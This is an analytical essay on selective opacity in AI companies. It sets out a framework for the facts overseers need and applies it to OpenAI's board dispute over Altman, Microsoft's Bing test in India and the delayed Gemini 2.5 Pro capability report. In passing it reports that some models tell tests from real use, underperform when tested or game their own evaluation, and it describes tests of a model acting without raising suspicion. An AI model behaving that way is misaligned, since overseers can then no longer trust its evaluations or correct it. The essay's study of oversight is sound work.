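# Selective opacity in AI companies and AI systems, and how it weakens oversight

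## What selective opacity means and how it weakens oversight

Selective opacity means disclosing some facts about an AI system or company while the facts an overseer would need to decide whether to intervene remain unavailable. It may be deliberate or unintentional. An overseer is anyone whose task is to check a developer or its systems: the company's own board, an outside evaluator, a regulator, a parliament, a third party affected by the system, or the public.

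The phrase "selective opacity" has no settled technical meaning and no literature of its own, but it joins two older subjects. Legal scholars and philosophers have written about opacity in algorithms, and management researchers have studied selective disclosure, in which a firm publishes accurate figures that leave a misleading impression of the whole. The definition above adds a test for which omissions matter. Keeping its office leases private does not make a developer selectively opaque, but publishing a long safety report on a model while omitting that its own engineers have been running the model for months with fewer restrictions probably does.

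AI companies publish a good deal about their models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common practice to release a system card, which sets out a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. It also counts twelve companies that published or updated a general plan for managing severe risks in 2025. However, it finds that developers hold critical information that outsiders lack, including the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (December 2025) reports on a study that found the industry withholding key information. A company can therefore publish a lot and still withhold essential information, so the amount it publishes does not show whether anything essential is missing.

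### Control-relevant variables

A control-relevant variable is a fact whose value would change an overseer's decision to permit, restrict, correct or stop an AI system. Formally, let *a*(x) be the action an overseer would take on learning that the variable has the value x. The variable is control-relevant if *a*(x₁) ≠ *a*(x₂) for some values x₁ and x₂ that the overseer considers possible. If the overseer would do the same thing whatever the value, not knowing it does not weaken oversight.

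The relevance of information therefore depends on who is asking for it. A regulator with no power over a model before its release can do little if it learns that the company is using the model internally, but the same news might lead the company's board to order a halt.

The companies' own risk plans contain what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, which require a company to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that they summarise, the company must apply security controls and safeguards if the rating is "High", and must halt further development if it is "Critical" until those controls meet a stricter standard. Under Meta's framework, the company must not release a model rated "High". An outsider who does not know the rating cannot tell which of these duties applies, or whether the company has met it.

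Six control-relevant variables recur in the disputes over AI companies between 2022 and 2026.

| Variable | The fact in question | The decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability level | How much a model could help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Whether to allow release, and under what conditions |
| Internal use | Whether the company already runs the model on its own work, and with what access | Whether to require checks before any outsider has the model |
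| Deployment plans | When, where and to whom the company means to offer a system | Whether to ask for tests or a delay while either is still possible |
| Model reasoning | What a model writes while working towards an answer (its chain of thought), and whether a monitor can read it | Whether to rely on test results and monitoring, or to demand other controls |
| Safeguards | Which protections surround the model, and how they held up under attack | Whether a capable model may stay in service |
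| Incidents | What a model or system did that its developer or user did not intend, and whom it affected | Whether to suspend, investigate, repair or warn |

The right response to a high capability score depends on how strong the safeguards are, so a system card that reports the score but is vague about the safeguards gives the reader little basis for deciding what to do. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, according to Bengio and colleagues. A published score for an earlier model may therefore understate what a company can already do.

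### Oversight as a loop

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight. Control acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the event or at the level of policy, and consists of detection, remediation and incentives for future prevention. Drawing on research on company boards, they note that overseers rely on indirect observation. Board members and regulators do not run the model themselves. They depend on information from the developer's staff, documents and instruments, so a gap in disclosure hinders them more than it would an engineer with access to the model.

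One can describe oversight as a loop with five steps. The overseer observes the system, judges it against some standard, decides whether to permit, restrict, correct or stop it, and makes sure someone carries out the correction. Then the overseer checks whether the correction worked by observing the system again.

The loop fits older accounts of accountability fairly well. The political scientist Mark Bovens sets out three conditions for accountability: outsiders can observe an agent's conduct (information), a competent body can require the agent to justify it (debate), and that body can impose consequences (judgment). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies these conditions to AI governance. Checking the correction is not a separate condition, but it should be for AI models, because fixes often hold only for the cases that somebody tested. For example, Bengio and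 colleagues cite work in which researchers got round safety training by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

A missing variable can break the loop at any step, and the damage differs with the place:

- If nobody reports an incident, the overseer has nothing to observe and the loop does not start.
- If a company publishes a test score without the conditions of the test, the overseer has an observation and no way of judging it.
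- If a deployment plan reaches the overseer after the launch, the decision is still open but the cheaper options have gone. One cannot delay a release that has happened.
- If a regulator restricts the public version of a model without knowing that the company runs the same model internally, the correction covers only part of the problem.
- If a developer announces a repair and gives no results from after the repair, the check is impossible.

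*State v. Loomis* is an example of failure at the second step. The case concerned COMPAS, a proprietary statistical tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had to rule on its use in sentencing without being able to verify its method. The court allowed the tool, but required written warnings about its limits and forbade judges to treat it as the determining factor. Rost observes that the obstacle was trade-secret law, since any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed the tool if given access. Without that assessment, the court had to rely on general caution instead of evidence about the tool.

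A health insurance case shows several steps failing together. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone, 2026) describes how a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used a tool named nH Predict to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Journalists at STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's predictions, and a Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool came into use. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed a denial won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed, so appeals reversed fewer than two denials in every thousand. The success rate on appeal may overstate how many of all the denials were wrong, since the patients who appealed may have had the strongest cases. Even so, a regulator who had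 seen the doubling and the two appeal figures would have had good reason to investigate. Those figures were in the company's records, and a federal court in Minnesota did not order the company to produce its internal documents on the tool until March 2026.

### How a fact goes missing

In the simplest case, the company has the information and chooses not to release it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this "shallow opacity", meaning that the party in power could explain but decides not to. Cofone calls it deliberate secrecy and argues for assessing it as a policy decision, with reasons that outsiders can test.

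Delay needs separate treatment because it is hard to notice later. If a company publishes its test results three months after a launch, anyone who compiles a list of disclosures a year later will count them as published, even though the overseer who had to make a decision at the time of the launch didn't have them.

A company may also narrow the scope of what it discloses. Each statement is true of the part it describes, but the reader has to notice what it leaves out. A test report may cover a model without its tools, or an investigation may cover one week of an episode that lasted five. Environmental analysts have long faced this problem. Trucost, which compiles data on corporate pollution, counts a disclosure only if it is quantitative and covers a company's operations worldwide. A company that admits to releasing arsenic without saying how much gets no credit.

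Some opacity comes from the model itself. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, because a model spreads its information over billions of parameters. They also report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and that some models in experiments have underperformed when tested. In such cases, the developer may understand the model no better than the regulator does. Rost argues that disclosure cures proprietary secrecy but not the opacity of systems that game their own evaluation or take part in their own governance.

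Even when a model is opaque by nature, the company's choices are partly responsible for what overseers can learn. Cofone notes that engineers who cannot explain a single output can still report what data went in, the error rates and how they tested the system. Developers also choose which models to build. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that commercial pressure leads companies to favour performance over interpretability, but also records that researchers dispute how far the two conflict. Training a model whose reasoning nobody can follow is not concealment, but it has the same effect on the overseer, and the company can at least disclose that decision.

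These sources of opacity should be kept apart because they need different remedies. Companies that refuse to publish need a duty to publish, and those that delay need a deadline. For reports that leave too much out, the remedy is an agreed list of what they must cover. When the model itself is opaque, more paperwork helps little, and the overseer needs better tools for inspecting it or stricter limits on what it may do.

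### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

Companies have defensible reasons for withholding some information. Bengio and colleagues accept three for withholding details of training data: protecting intellectual property, keeping a competitive advantage and improving the model's security. They add that withholding these details can also conceal the use of unlicensed material.

Security is the strongest reason for withholding information in most cases that involve dangerous capabilities. A detailed account of how testers defeated a safeguard also shows others how to defeat it. Tran reports that companies also argue that access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would let others remove its protections, and that publishing one system's code may expose weaknesses in others. Tran is sceptical of their motive and describes opacity as a competitive asset that firms present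 as responsibility. The same decision can serve both security and a company's competitive interests, so arguing about motives seldom settles whether a particular fact should be disclosed.

Cofone's treatment of a related defence, that people would game a system if they knew how it worked, is more useful because it can be checked. The defence holds only if people can change the features that the company would disclose, the change is easy, and it does not actually improve their standing. A borrower who pays bills on time for several years to satisfy a credit model fails the last condition, because they have become a better borrower. Cofone concedes that the concern about trade secrets is often legitimate in competitive consumer markets, but finds it much weaker where a system is publicly funded or decides on credit, employment or insurance. A company can also disclose a system's error rates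 without revealing its code.

Privacy is another reason to withhold details of an incident. The record may contain users' conversations or patients' files, and publishing it in full would do more harm to the people already affected. A company may also have reason to withhold details while it is still investigating. Early findings are often wrong, an attacker may still be inside the system, and naming a cause too soon may mislead the people the company wants to warn.

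These reasons are all real, but each justifies less silence than companies sometimes use it to defend. Privacy is a reason to withhold names and messages, but publishing a count of the people affected harms none of them. Security is a stronger reason to withhold the method of an attack than the fact that it took place. An open investigation is a reason to mark a finding as provisional, but only until the investigation ends. Cofone's question for a company that declines to answer is useful in the later cases: what specifically would this specific disclosure compromise?

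Often the solution is to limit who sees the information. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that disclosure to an expert government agency is more familiar and less controversial than disclosure to everyone, and that some public disclosures are harmless but useless to readers without technical training. Courts have long had ways to limit disclosure. A protective order lets the parties to a case see documents that they may not pass on, and in an in-camera review only the judge examines them. In the UnitedHealth case, the Minnesota court ordered the disclosure of particular categories of documents to particular parties and left the source code unpublished. Tiered disclosure applies the same idea to AI developers by giving the public a summary and regulators or vetted reviewers the details.

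### Measuring selective disclosure

Research on corporate environmental reporting offers a way to put a number on the gap between how much a company discloses and how much of what matters it discloses. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, define the magnitude of selective disclosure as the absolute disclosure ratio minus the weighted disclosure ratio:

selective disclosure = (items disclosed ÷ relevant items) − (weight of items disclosed ÷ weight of all relevant items)

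The first ratio is the share of relevant environmental indicators that a company has published. Trucost selects the relevant indicators from more than 700, based on the company's industries. The second ratio weights each indicator by the estimated dollar cost of the environmental damage. To get this cost, Trucost estimates the physical quantity behind the indicator and multiplies it by a cost per unit, for instance $31 for a ton of greenhouse gas. The weighted ratio is therefore the share of a company's estimated damage that its published figures cover.

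In the simplest example, a company has two relevant indicators, greenhouse gases that cause $300,000 of damage and arsenic that causes $700,000. If it publishes only the greenhouse gas figure, it has disclosed half its indicators but only 30% of the damage, so it scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Publishing only the arsenic figure would give it 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The scale runs from nearly −1 to nearly +1, and a positive score means the company has disclosed the milder items. A firm could disclose 99 of 100 indicators and still score 0.98 if the missing one did ten thousand times the damage of each of the others.

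The calculation might apply to AI as follows. Suppose an overseer needs ten facts about a model, and the developer publishes eight. The two it withholds, say the results of a test for dangerous capabilities and the extent of internal use, carry 60% of the total weight. The developer has disclosed 80% of the items but only 40% of the weight, so the measure is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the two withheld facts carried only 20% of the weight, the measure would be zero, even though the developer had published the same eight facts.

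The result therefore depends on the weights, which is where the analogy with pollution is weakest. Trucost could draw on academic estimates of what a ton of each pollutant costs society. No comparable estimates exist for facts about AI systems, and two reasonable overseers might weight internal use quite differently. Adding up weights also fits poorly with decisions that depend on a single fact, such as whether a model has crossed the threshold at which its developer promised to stop. The formula also requires the overseer to know the full list of relevant items already. Pollution registries make that possible for a steelworks, but for a new AI model the missing item may be one that nobody outside the company knew to ask about.

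A company scores zero if it discloses everything (1 − 1 = 0) or nothing (0 − 0 = 0). In the working-paper version of the study, Marquis and Toffel explain that neither company misrepresents itself. They also repeated their analysis without the companies that disclosed nothing and got nearly identical results. Giving both companies the same score is sensible in a study of misleading impressions, but an overseer with a decision to make is unlikely to treat them alike. The measure is therefore best read together with the plain weighted ratio, which is 1 for the company that discloses everything and 0 for the one that discloses nothing.

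In the published study of 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007, the more environmentally damaging firms were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny and greater exposure to global norms. This has some bearing on AI companies because it suggests that scrutiny restrains selective disclosure when outsiders can detect it. However, the finding is a correlation from one field of reporting, in which outsiders could estimate a firm's pollution from its industry and revenue.

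### When silence is informative

An overseer who receives no report must decide what the silence means. The economics of voluntary disclosure began with a surprisingly optimistic answer, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed around 1980. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1979) models buyers who assume that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable. A seller with the best product will therefore prove its quality. Buyers then know that every silent seller has something less than the best, so the second-best seller gains by disclosing too, and then the third. Eventually only the seller with the worst product has no reason to disclose, so buyers can infer the worst from silence.

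If that held for AI companies, selective opacity would hardly matter, because everyone would assume the worst about each omission and be right. But the result requires strong conditions. Sellers must be able to prove their claims at no cost, and buyers must know that the seller has the information. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, noted that most existing theories predicted full disclosure when credible announcements were possible, and set out to explain why managers still disclose selectively. *An Empirical Assessment of Voluntary Disclosure Theory* describes one explanation, developed by Dye and Robert Verrecchia, in which a firm's performance must exceed some threshold before disclosure is worth the cost, so middling and bad performers both stay silent. Another explanation, associated with Dye (1985), *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, is that outsiders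 cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

The second explanation applies to AI incidents, since a company may fail to notice what its models have done. Suppose that an incident occurs with probability 0.3 in a given period, and that the company detects half of all incidents and never reports one that did not occur. If the overseer hears nothing, how likely is it that an incident took place?

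If the company always discloses the incidents it detects, the probability of a report is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the probability of silence is 0.85. That 0.85 includes a 0.15 probability of an undetected incident, so the probability of an incident given silence is 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 18%. This is lower than the initial 30%, so silence provides some information. If the company always hides what it detects, it is silent whether or not an incident occurs, and the probability stays at 30%.

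The overseer hears nothing in either case. An overseer who assumes full disclosure when the company hides its incidents will estimate the risk at 18% when it is 30%. If that overseer would open an inquiry at 25%, the mistake changes the decision, so the company's disclosure policy is itself a control-relevant variable by the definition given earlier.

Intermediate policies fall in between. Write p for the probability of an incident, d for the chance of detecting it and q for the chance that the company discloses what it detects. Then

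P(incident | silence) = p(1 − dq) ÷ (1 − pdq)

With q at one half and the other numbers unchanged, the answer is about 24%. The formula also shows how much better detection helps an outside overseer. If the company raises its detection rate from 50% to 90% and discloses everything it finds, an overseer who hears nothing can put the risk at about 4%. If the company discloses nothing, the overseer's estimate stays at 30%. Better detection helps the company in both cases, but it helps the overseer only to the extent that the company discloses what it finds.

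An overseer also can't easily work out the policy by waiting. Under full disclosure, each period has an 85% chance of passing without a report, so if the periods are independent, ten silent periods in a row would happen about one time in five (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.2). A regulator reading quarterly reports could go two and a half years without a notice and still have only weak evidence that the company was hiding anything. To learn more, the regulator needs more than the company's silence, such as a legal duty to report with penalties for breach, access to the incident log, or a regular statement that the company has looked for incidents and found none.

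## Deployment plans and OpenAI's board, 2022 to 2023

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman. They announced that he was "not consistently candid in his communications" and, as HuffPost reported, that this had hindered the board's work. Four days later the company agreed to rehire him, and two of the independent directors resigned. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but several have since said they lacked reliable information about what he was doing with the company.

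### What the directors could do and needed to know

At the time, a nonprofit fully owned the business that sold ChatGPT, so the nonprofit's directors were responsible for the whole company. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* explains that this structure was meant to keep the company focused on AI that benefits humanity and to shield it from commercial pressure.

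David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer told the jury that a nonprofit's directors oversee its managers rather than manage it themselves, choose and evaluate the chief executive, and may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony is a conventional account of a board's duties. Short of dismissing Altman, OpenAI's directors could presumably have asked for more tests before a launch, attached conditions to it or told him to wait.

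The directors could use these milder powers only if they heard of a launch before it happened. They also needed to know whether a model had passed the company's safety checks, since directors do not test models themselves. One check was the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. In a 2023 document, Microsoft described it as a joint review before the first release or "downstream deployment" of models above agreed capability thresholds. The directors could learn from the committee's decision whether a model had passed this check, provided that someone reported the decision to them accurately.

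Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, said in her testimony for the Musk trial that OpenAI's whole structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

### The launch of ChatGPT

Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher and one of the directors who removed Altman, gave her account on a podcast in May 2024. Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) called it her fullest to date. She said that nobody informed the board before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* quotes her as saying, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She also said that Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as a director with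 no financial interest in the company.

Another director, Shivon Zilis, has supported Toner's account of the launch, this time under oath. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Neither woman is a neutral witness. Toner was defending her decision to dismiss Altman, while Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. But their interests differ, and both say the board had no proper notice.

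Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, were also on the board, and it is hard to believe that they did not know about the launch. The outside directors, whose job was to check the executives, were the ones who had not been told. A board can therefore be unable to act on a fact even when some of its members know it.

Toner's other main complaint was that Altman had on several occasions given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said this made it basically impossible for them to know how well those processes worked. Inaccurate information of this kind is probably worse for oversight than failing to tell directors about a launch. They will learn of the launch when it happens, but if they wrongly believe that a safety review has taken place, they have no reason to ask again.

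The most specific example comes from a book about OpenAI by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders' accounts. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt in which Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

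### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned as a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, alleged in the *New York Times* that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. He said that some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that others had told him Microsoft did not have the same committee's approval. He also said the committee learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Much of this was second-hand, so it was fairly weak evidence on its own.

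In February 2023 Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered Microsoft's chatbot months before its troubled public launch. Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That statement may accurately describe how the tests began, but it does not specify which models Microsoft added later.

In the first version of the *Times* article, which NZ Herald carried, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied Kokotajlo's allegation, saying that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The denial influenced how others judged the story. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed, and noted that Microsoft denied the only specific one.

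Shaw then reversed his position. In the updated article, which the blogger JL (2024) reposted, he said further research had found "a small flight" (a limited trial) that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The joint committee had not reviewed the trial beforehand but later gave its approval. Microsoft had confirmed the central allegation. Its statement did not settle whether the committee found out the way Kokotajlo described, or whether it could have stopped the wider release and chose not to.

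Shaw's statement also does not show what OpenAI's directors knew. The main source on that is again Hagey, who writes that Altman failed to tell the board that Microsoft had run the test without approval.

### Altman's reply and the WilmerHale review

Altman disputes the general charge of dishonesty. When Musk's lawyer asked him on cross-examination in May 2026 whether he had misled people in business, he answered "I do not think so" (DW). He called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors gave little reason for it beyond claiming that he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz, 2026). He also testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stayed out of decisions where appropriate (The Mendocino Voice). That testimony was about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he had invested, so it only partly addresses Toner's complaint about the Startup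 Fund.

In December 2023, a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings, and the new board expressed full confidence in Altman. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

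According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust. WilmerHale ruled out concerns about product safety and security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers and partners. Altman's defenders can fairly cite this against the claim that the directors had discovered a dangerous model. However, the list does not include statements to the board, which were the subject of Toner's complaint. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors' announcement of 17 November, which cited a lack of candour, had accurately described their reasons.

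A reader of the summary therefore learns that the directors gave their reasons honestly, but not whether those reasons were correct. For example, readers cannot learn from it whether Altman told the directors that the joint committee had approved three enhancements, or whether the committee had done so, although the lawyers had the documents and witnesses to investigate this. OODA Loop (2024) noted that OpenAI did not publish the investigation report itself. The review of a dispute about withheld information was thus selectively opaque by the definition used here, at least towards outsiders who had to decide whether to trust the new arrangements. OpenAI may have had good reasons to protect the people interviewed, but it could still have stated whether particular reports to the board were accurate.

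### Testimony at the Musk trial

At the 2026 trial, former directors testified that they removed Altman for a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Sutskever testified that he had gathered evidence of what he described as a pattern of deception.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, gave a more specific example. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony doesn't directly prove what Altman told the directors, but it makes their complaint more plausible because it involves the same kind of statement about the same kind of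 review. Murati was not simply an opponent of Altman. In 2023, she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of why they were removing him.

The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its original charitable purpose, so the verdict does not show that Altman kept his directors properly informed. The judge had also told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (AP, *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026).

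### Would the directors have decided differently?

The GPT-4 enhancements are the clearest case in which the board might have decided differently. If Hagey's account is right, the joint committee had approved only one of the three, and directors who knew this could have held back the other two until the committee ruled on them. This modest step would have been hard for Altman to oppose, since he was citing the committee's approval himself. The committee may have rejected the other two or not finished reviewing them.

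If the directors had been told about ChatGPT before its launch, they could have asked for a delay or a smaller release. Zilis's testimony suggests that they would at least have wanted to discuss it, but it is much more doubtful that they would have stopped it. They knew about ChatGPT from the day it appeared, yet it stayed on the market and Altman kept his job for almost another year. They may have objected to the lack of notice without having any great objection to the product, or withdrawing a popular product may have been far harder than delaying an unreleased one. Their conduct after the launch therefore doesn't show what they would have done before it.

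The India test probably did little harm. According to AIChief, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model posed no significant risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents for more powerful models. If Kokotajlo is right, even the committee whose approval Microsoft had skipped did not object strongly enough to block the wider release. OpenAI's directors, who knew less about the technology, would probably not have blocked it either. The test mattered more as evidence about the review process. Directors who knew that Microsoft had bypassed the committee once would have had good reason to ask for the committee's records instead of relying on the chief executive's account of them.

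The dismissal is harder to assess, because by November 2023 the directors knew enough to act and still failed to make their decision last. Employees threatened to quit, and the directors could not persuade them or the other executives that Altman had to go. Regular written reports might have helped, because the board could have compared them with what it later learned and shown the staff the differences. But the directors disclosed very little of the evidence they did have, and Murati's request for a fuller justification suggests that this hurt them. Nobody can know whether a detailed public explanation would have kept the staff's support. Even well-informed directors are limited in what they can do when the company depends on employees who can leave together.

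### Reporting to the board since 2023

Along with the WilmerHale summary, OpenAI announced new corporate governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, additional board committees and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The stronger policy is relevant to complaints like the one about the Startup Fund. The hotline addresses a different weakness. Employees such as Kokotajlo had heard about the India test, but on Hagey's account, Altman had not told the directors about it. However, OpenAI did not specify in the announcement whether hotline reports go to the directors, nor did it commit to notifying them before a launch. An internal hotline also does not replace legal protection for whistleblowers.

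In May 2024 OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions for all its projects. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman would lead it, so the executive the directors needed to check was also in charge of advising them. In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent, and Altman was no longer a member. The company said that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases, and that the committee could delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

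A 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware changed the board's structure again and left the nonprofit in control of a restructured for-profit company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, reports that the agreement required one additional director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. He is one of two directors, out of eleven, who do not also sit on the for-profit's board. Such directors have fewer conflicting duties, but they depend on management for information, as Toner and McCauley did.

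Of these changes, the briefing duty most directly addresses Toner's complaints. It gives directors information while they can still delay a release, and it lets them ask the people who evaluated a model about their results. It would clearly apply to the launch of a major new model, but less clearly to a case like the one in India, where a business partner added an early version of a model to a small trial of its own product.

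## Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1: capability tests published late or not at all

OpenAI's directors could question the company's staff, but customers, outside researchers and most governments depend on what a developer publishes about a model, mainly in its system card. In spring 2025, two leading developers released models without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March and published the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities about five weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not publish a separate system card for the model.

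### What a system card reports

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, combines several kinds of test. It begins with ordinary abilities such as mathematics and programming, where the company wants a high score. It then compares how often this model and an older one broke Google's content rules. The longest part covers dangerous capabilities in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; AI research; and the skills a model would need to get round human oversight.

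Google has defined one or more critical capability levels for each area. A model that reaches one may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. For example, a model reaches one of the cyberattack levels if it cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Google also sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under the threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the level. If a model crosses the threshold, Google tests more often and brings forward its work on safeguards.

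Capability test results are most useful by release day, when a developer can still add safeguards or delay the release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Results published a month later can still lead to new safeguards, but people will have used the model without them for that month. Even good results published on time don't prove that a model is safe, partly because some models can distinguish tests from real use.

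### The White House commitment

In July 2023 Google, OpenAI and other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), that commitment covered major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified.

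The quoted words contain no deadline, and the dispute is about whether they imply one. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* treated the missing card as a breach. Its *We need to know what's happening with AI* was more cautious and acknowledged the argument that the commitments did not specifically require a card to be released with the model. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

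Google has the stronger argument on the wording alone. But if the commitment has no deadline, a company can delay a report indefinitely without breaking it, as long as it still says it will publish. It is hard to see why a government would have wanted such a promise. The promise has a purpose if it means that a report should be available when people have to decide whether to use or restrict the model.

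### Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025

| Date (2025) | What Google published | What outsiders could learn about dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | The model, labelled experimental | Nothing |
| 16 April | First version of the card | Google listed dangerous-capability tests among its evaluations but gave no results |
| 28 April | Updated card | Unnamed outside testers had taken part; the results probably appeared too |
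| 9 May | Card updated for a newer version of the model | The model had reached no critical level but had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks |

In its launch announcement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google claimed to lead common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer pointed out that the announcement did not contain the word "safety". Twenty-two days after the announcement, Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The card had a full page of benchmark scores against competitors' models and a short table on content rules, showing for instance that the model broke them slightly less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. It mentioned dangerous-capability tests in one line of a list of evaluation types, and Google promised a separate report on them "soon". An AI governance expert quoted in Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*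 called the safety information "meager".

Google probably published the full results on 28 April, 34 days after the release, and certainly by 9 May. The campaign group PauseAI, in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, dates the first mention of "third party external testers" to an update on 28 April. In the May card, the phrase appears in the section on dangerous capabilities, where Google also notes that it has corrected some earlier results.

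On a new set of cybersecurity challenges, the March version solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, where "hard" means the level of an experienced professional. Google judged this too weak for the critical level, but it passed the alert threshold, and Google thought a revision might reach the critical level within the next few months. On biological, radiological and nuclear questions, the model often gave more detailed and accurate answers than its predecessors, but it did not consistently get users past the main obstacles to making a weapon. It passed 2 of 5 tests of acting without raising suspicion and 2 of 11 tests of understanding and changing its own situation.

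For five weeks outsiders knew none of this. Transformer noted that it was unclear for weeks whether Google had done any safety testing, let alone what it had found. According to PauseAI, a Google spokesperson said the model had been tested before release. The spokesperson did not specify which tests, and outsiders had only the company's word that any had been done.

Even the published cards leave some doubt about when Google ran the dangerous-capability tests. In April, Google listed them among the evaluations it had run "prior to release". In the May version, Google dropped that phrase from the sentence and moved the tests to their own section. This may be ordinary editing, since Google rewrote much of the page. But Google also says in the May card that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. It is therefore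 unclear whether Google had the new model's results on 25 March or was relying on the old model's. If it was relying on the old results, it discovered the cybersecurity alert after the public already had the model.

The role of outside testers is similarly unclear. In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported DeepMind's reply that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But Google had told Time magazine that it shared the model with the institute only after the release. If both statements are true, the institute tested the model too late to influence the decision to release it.

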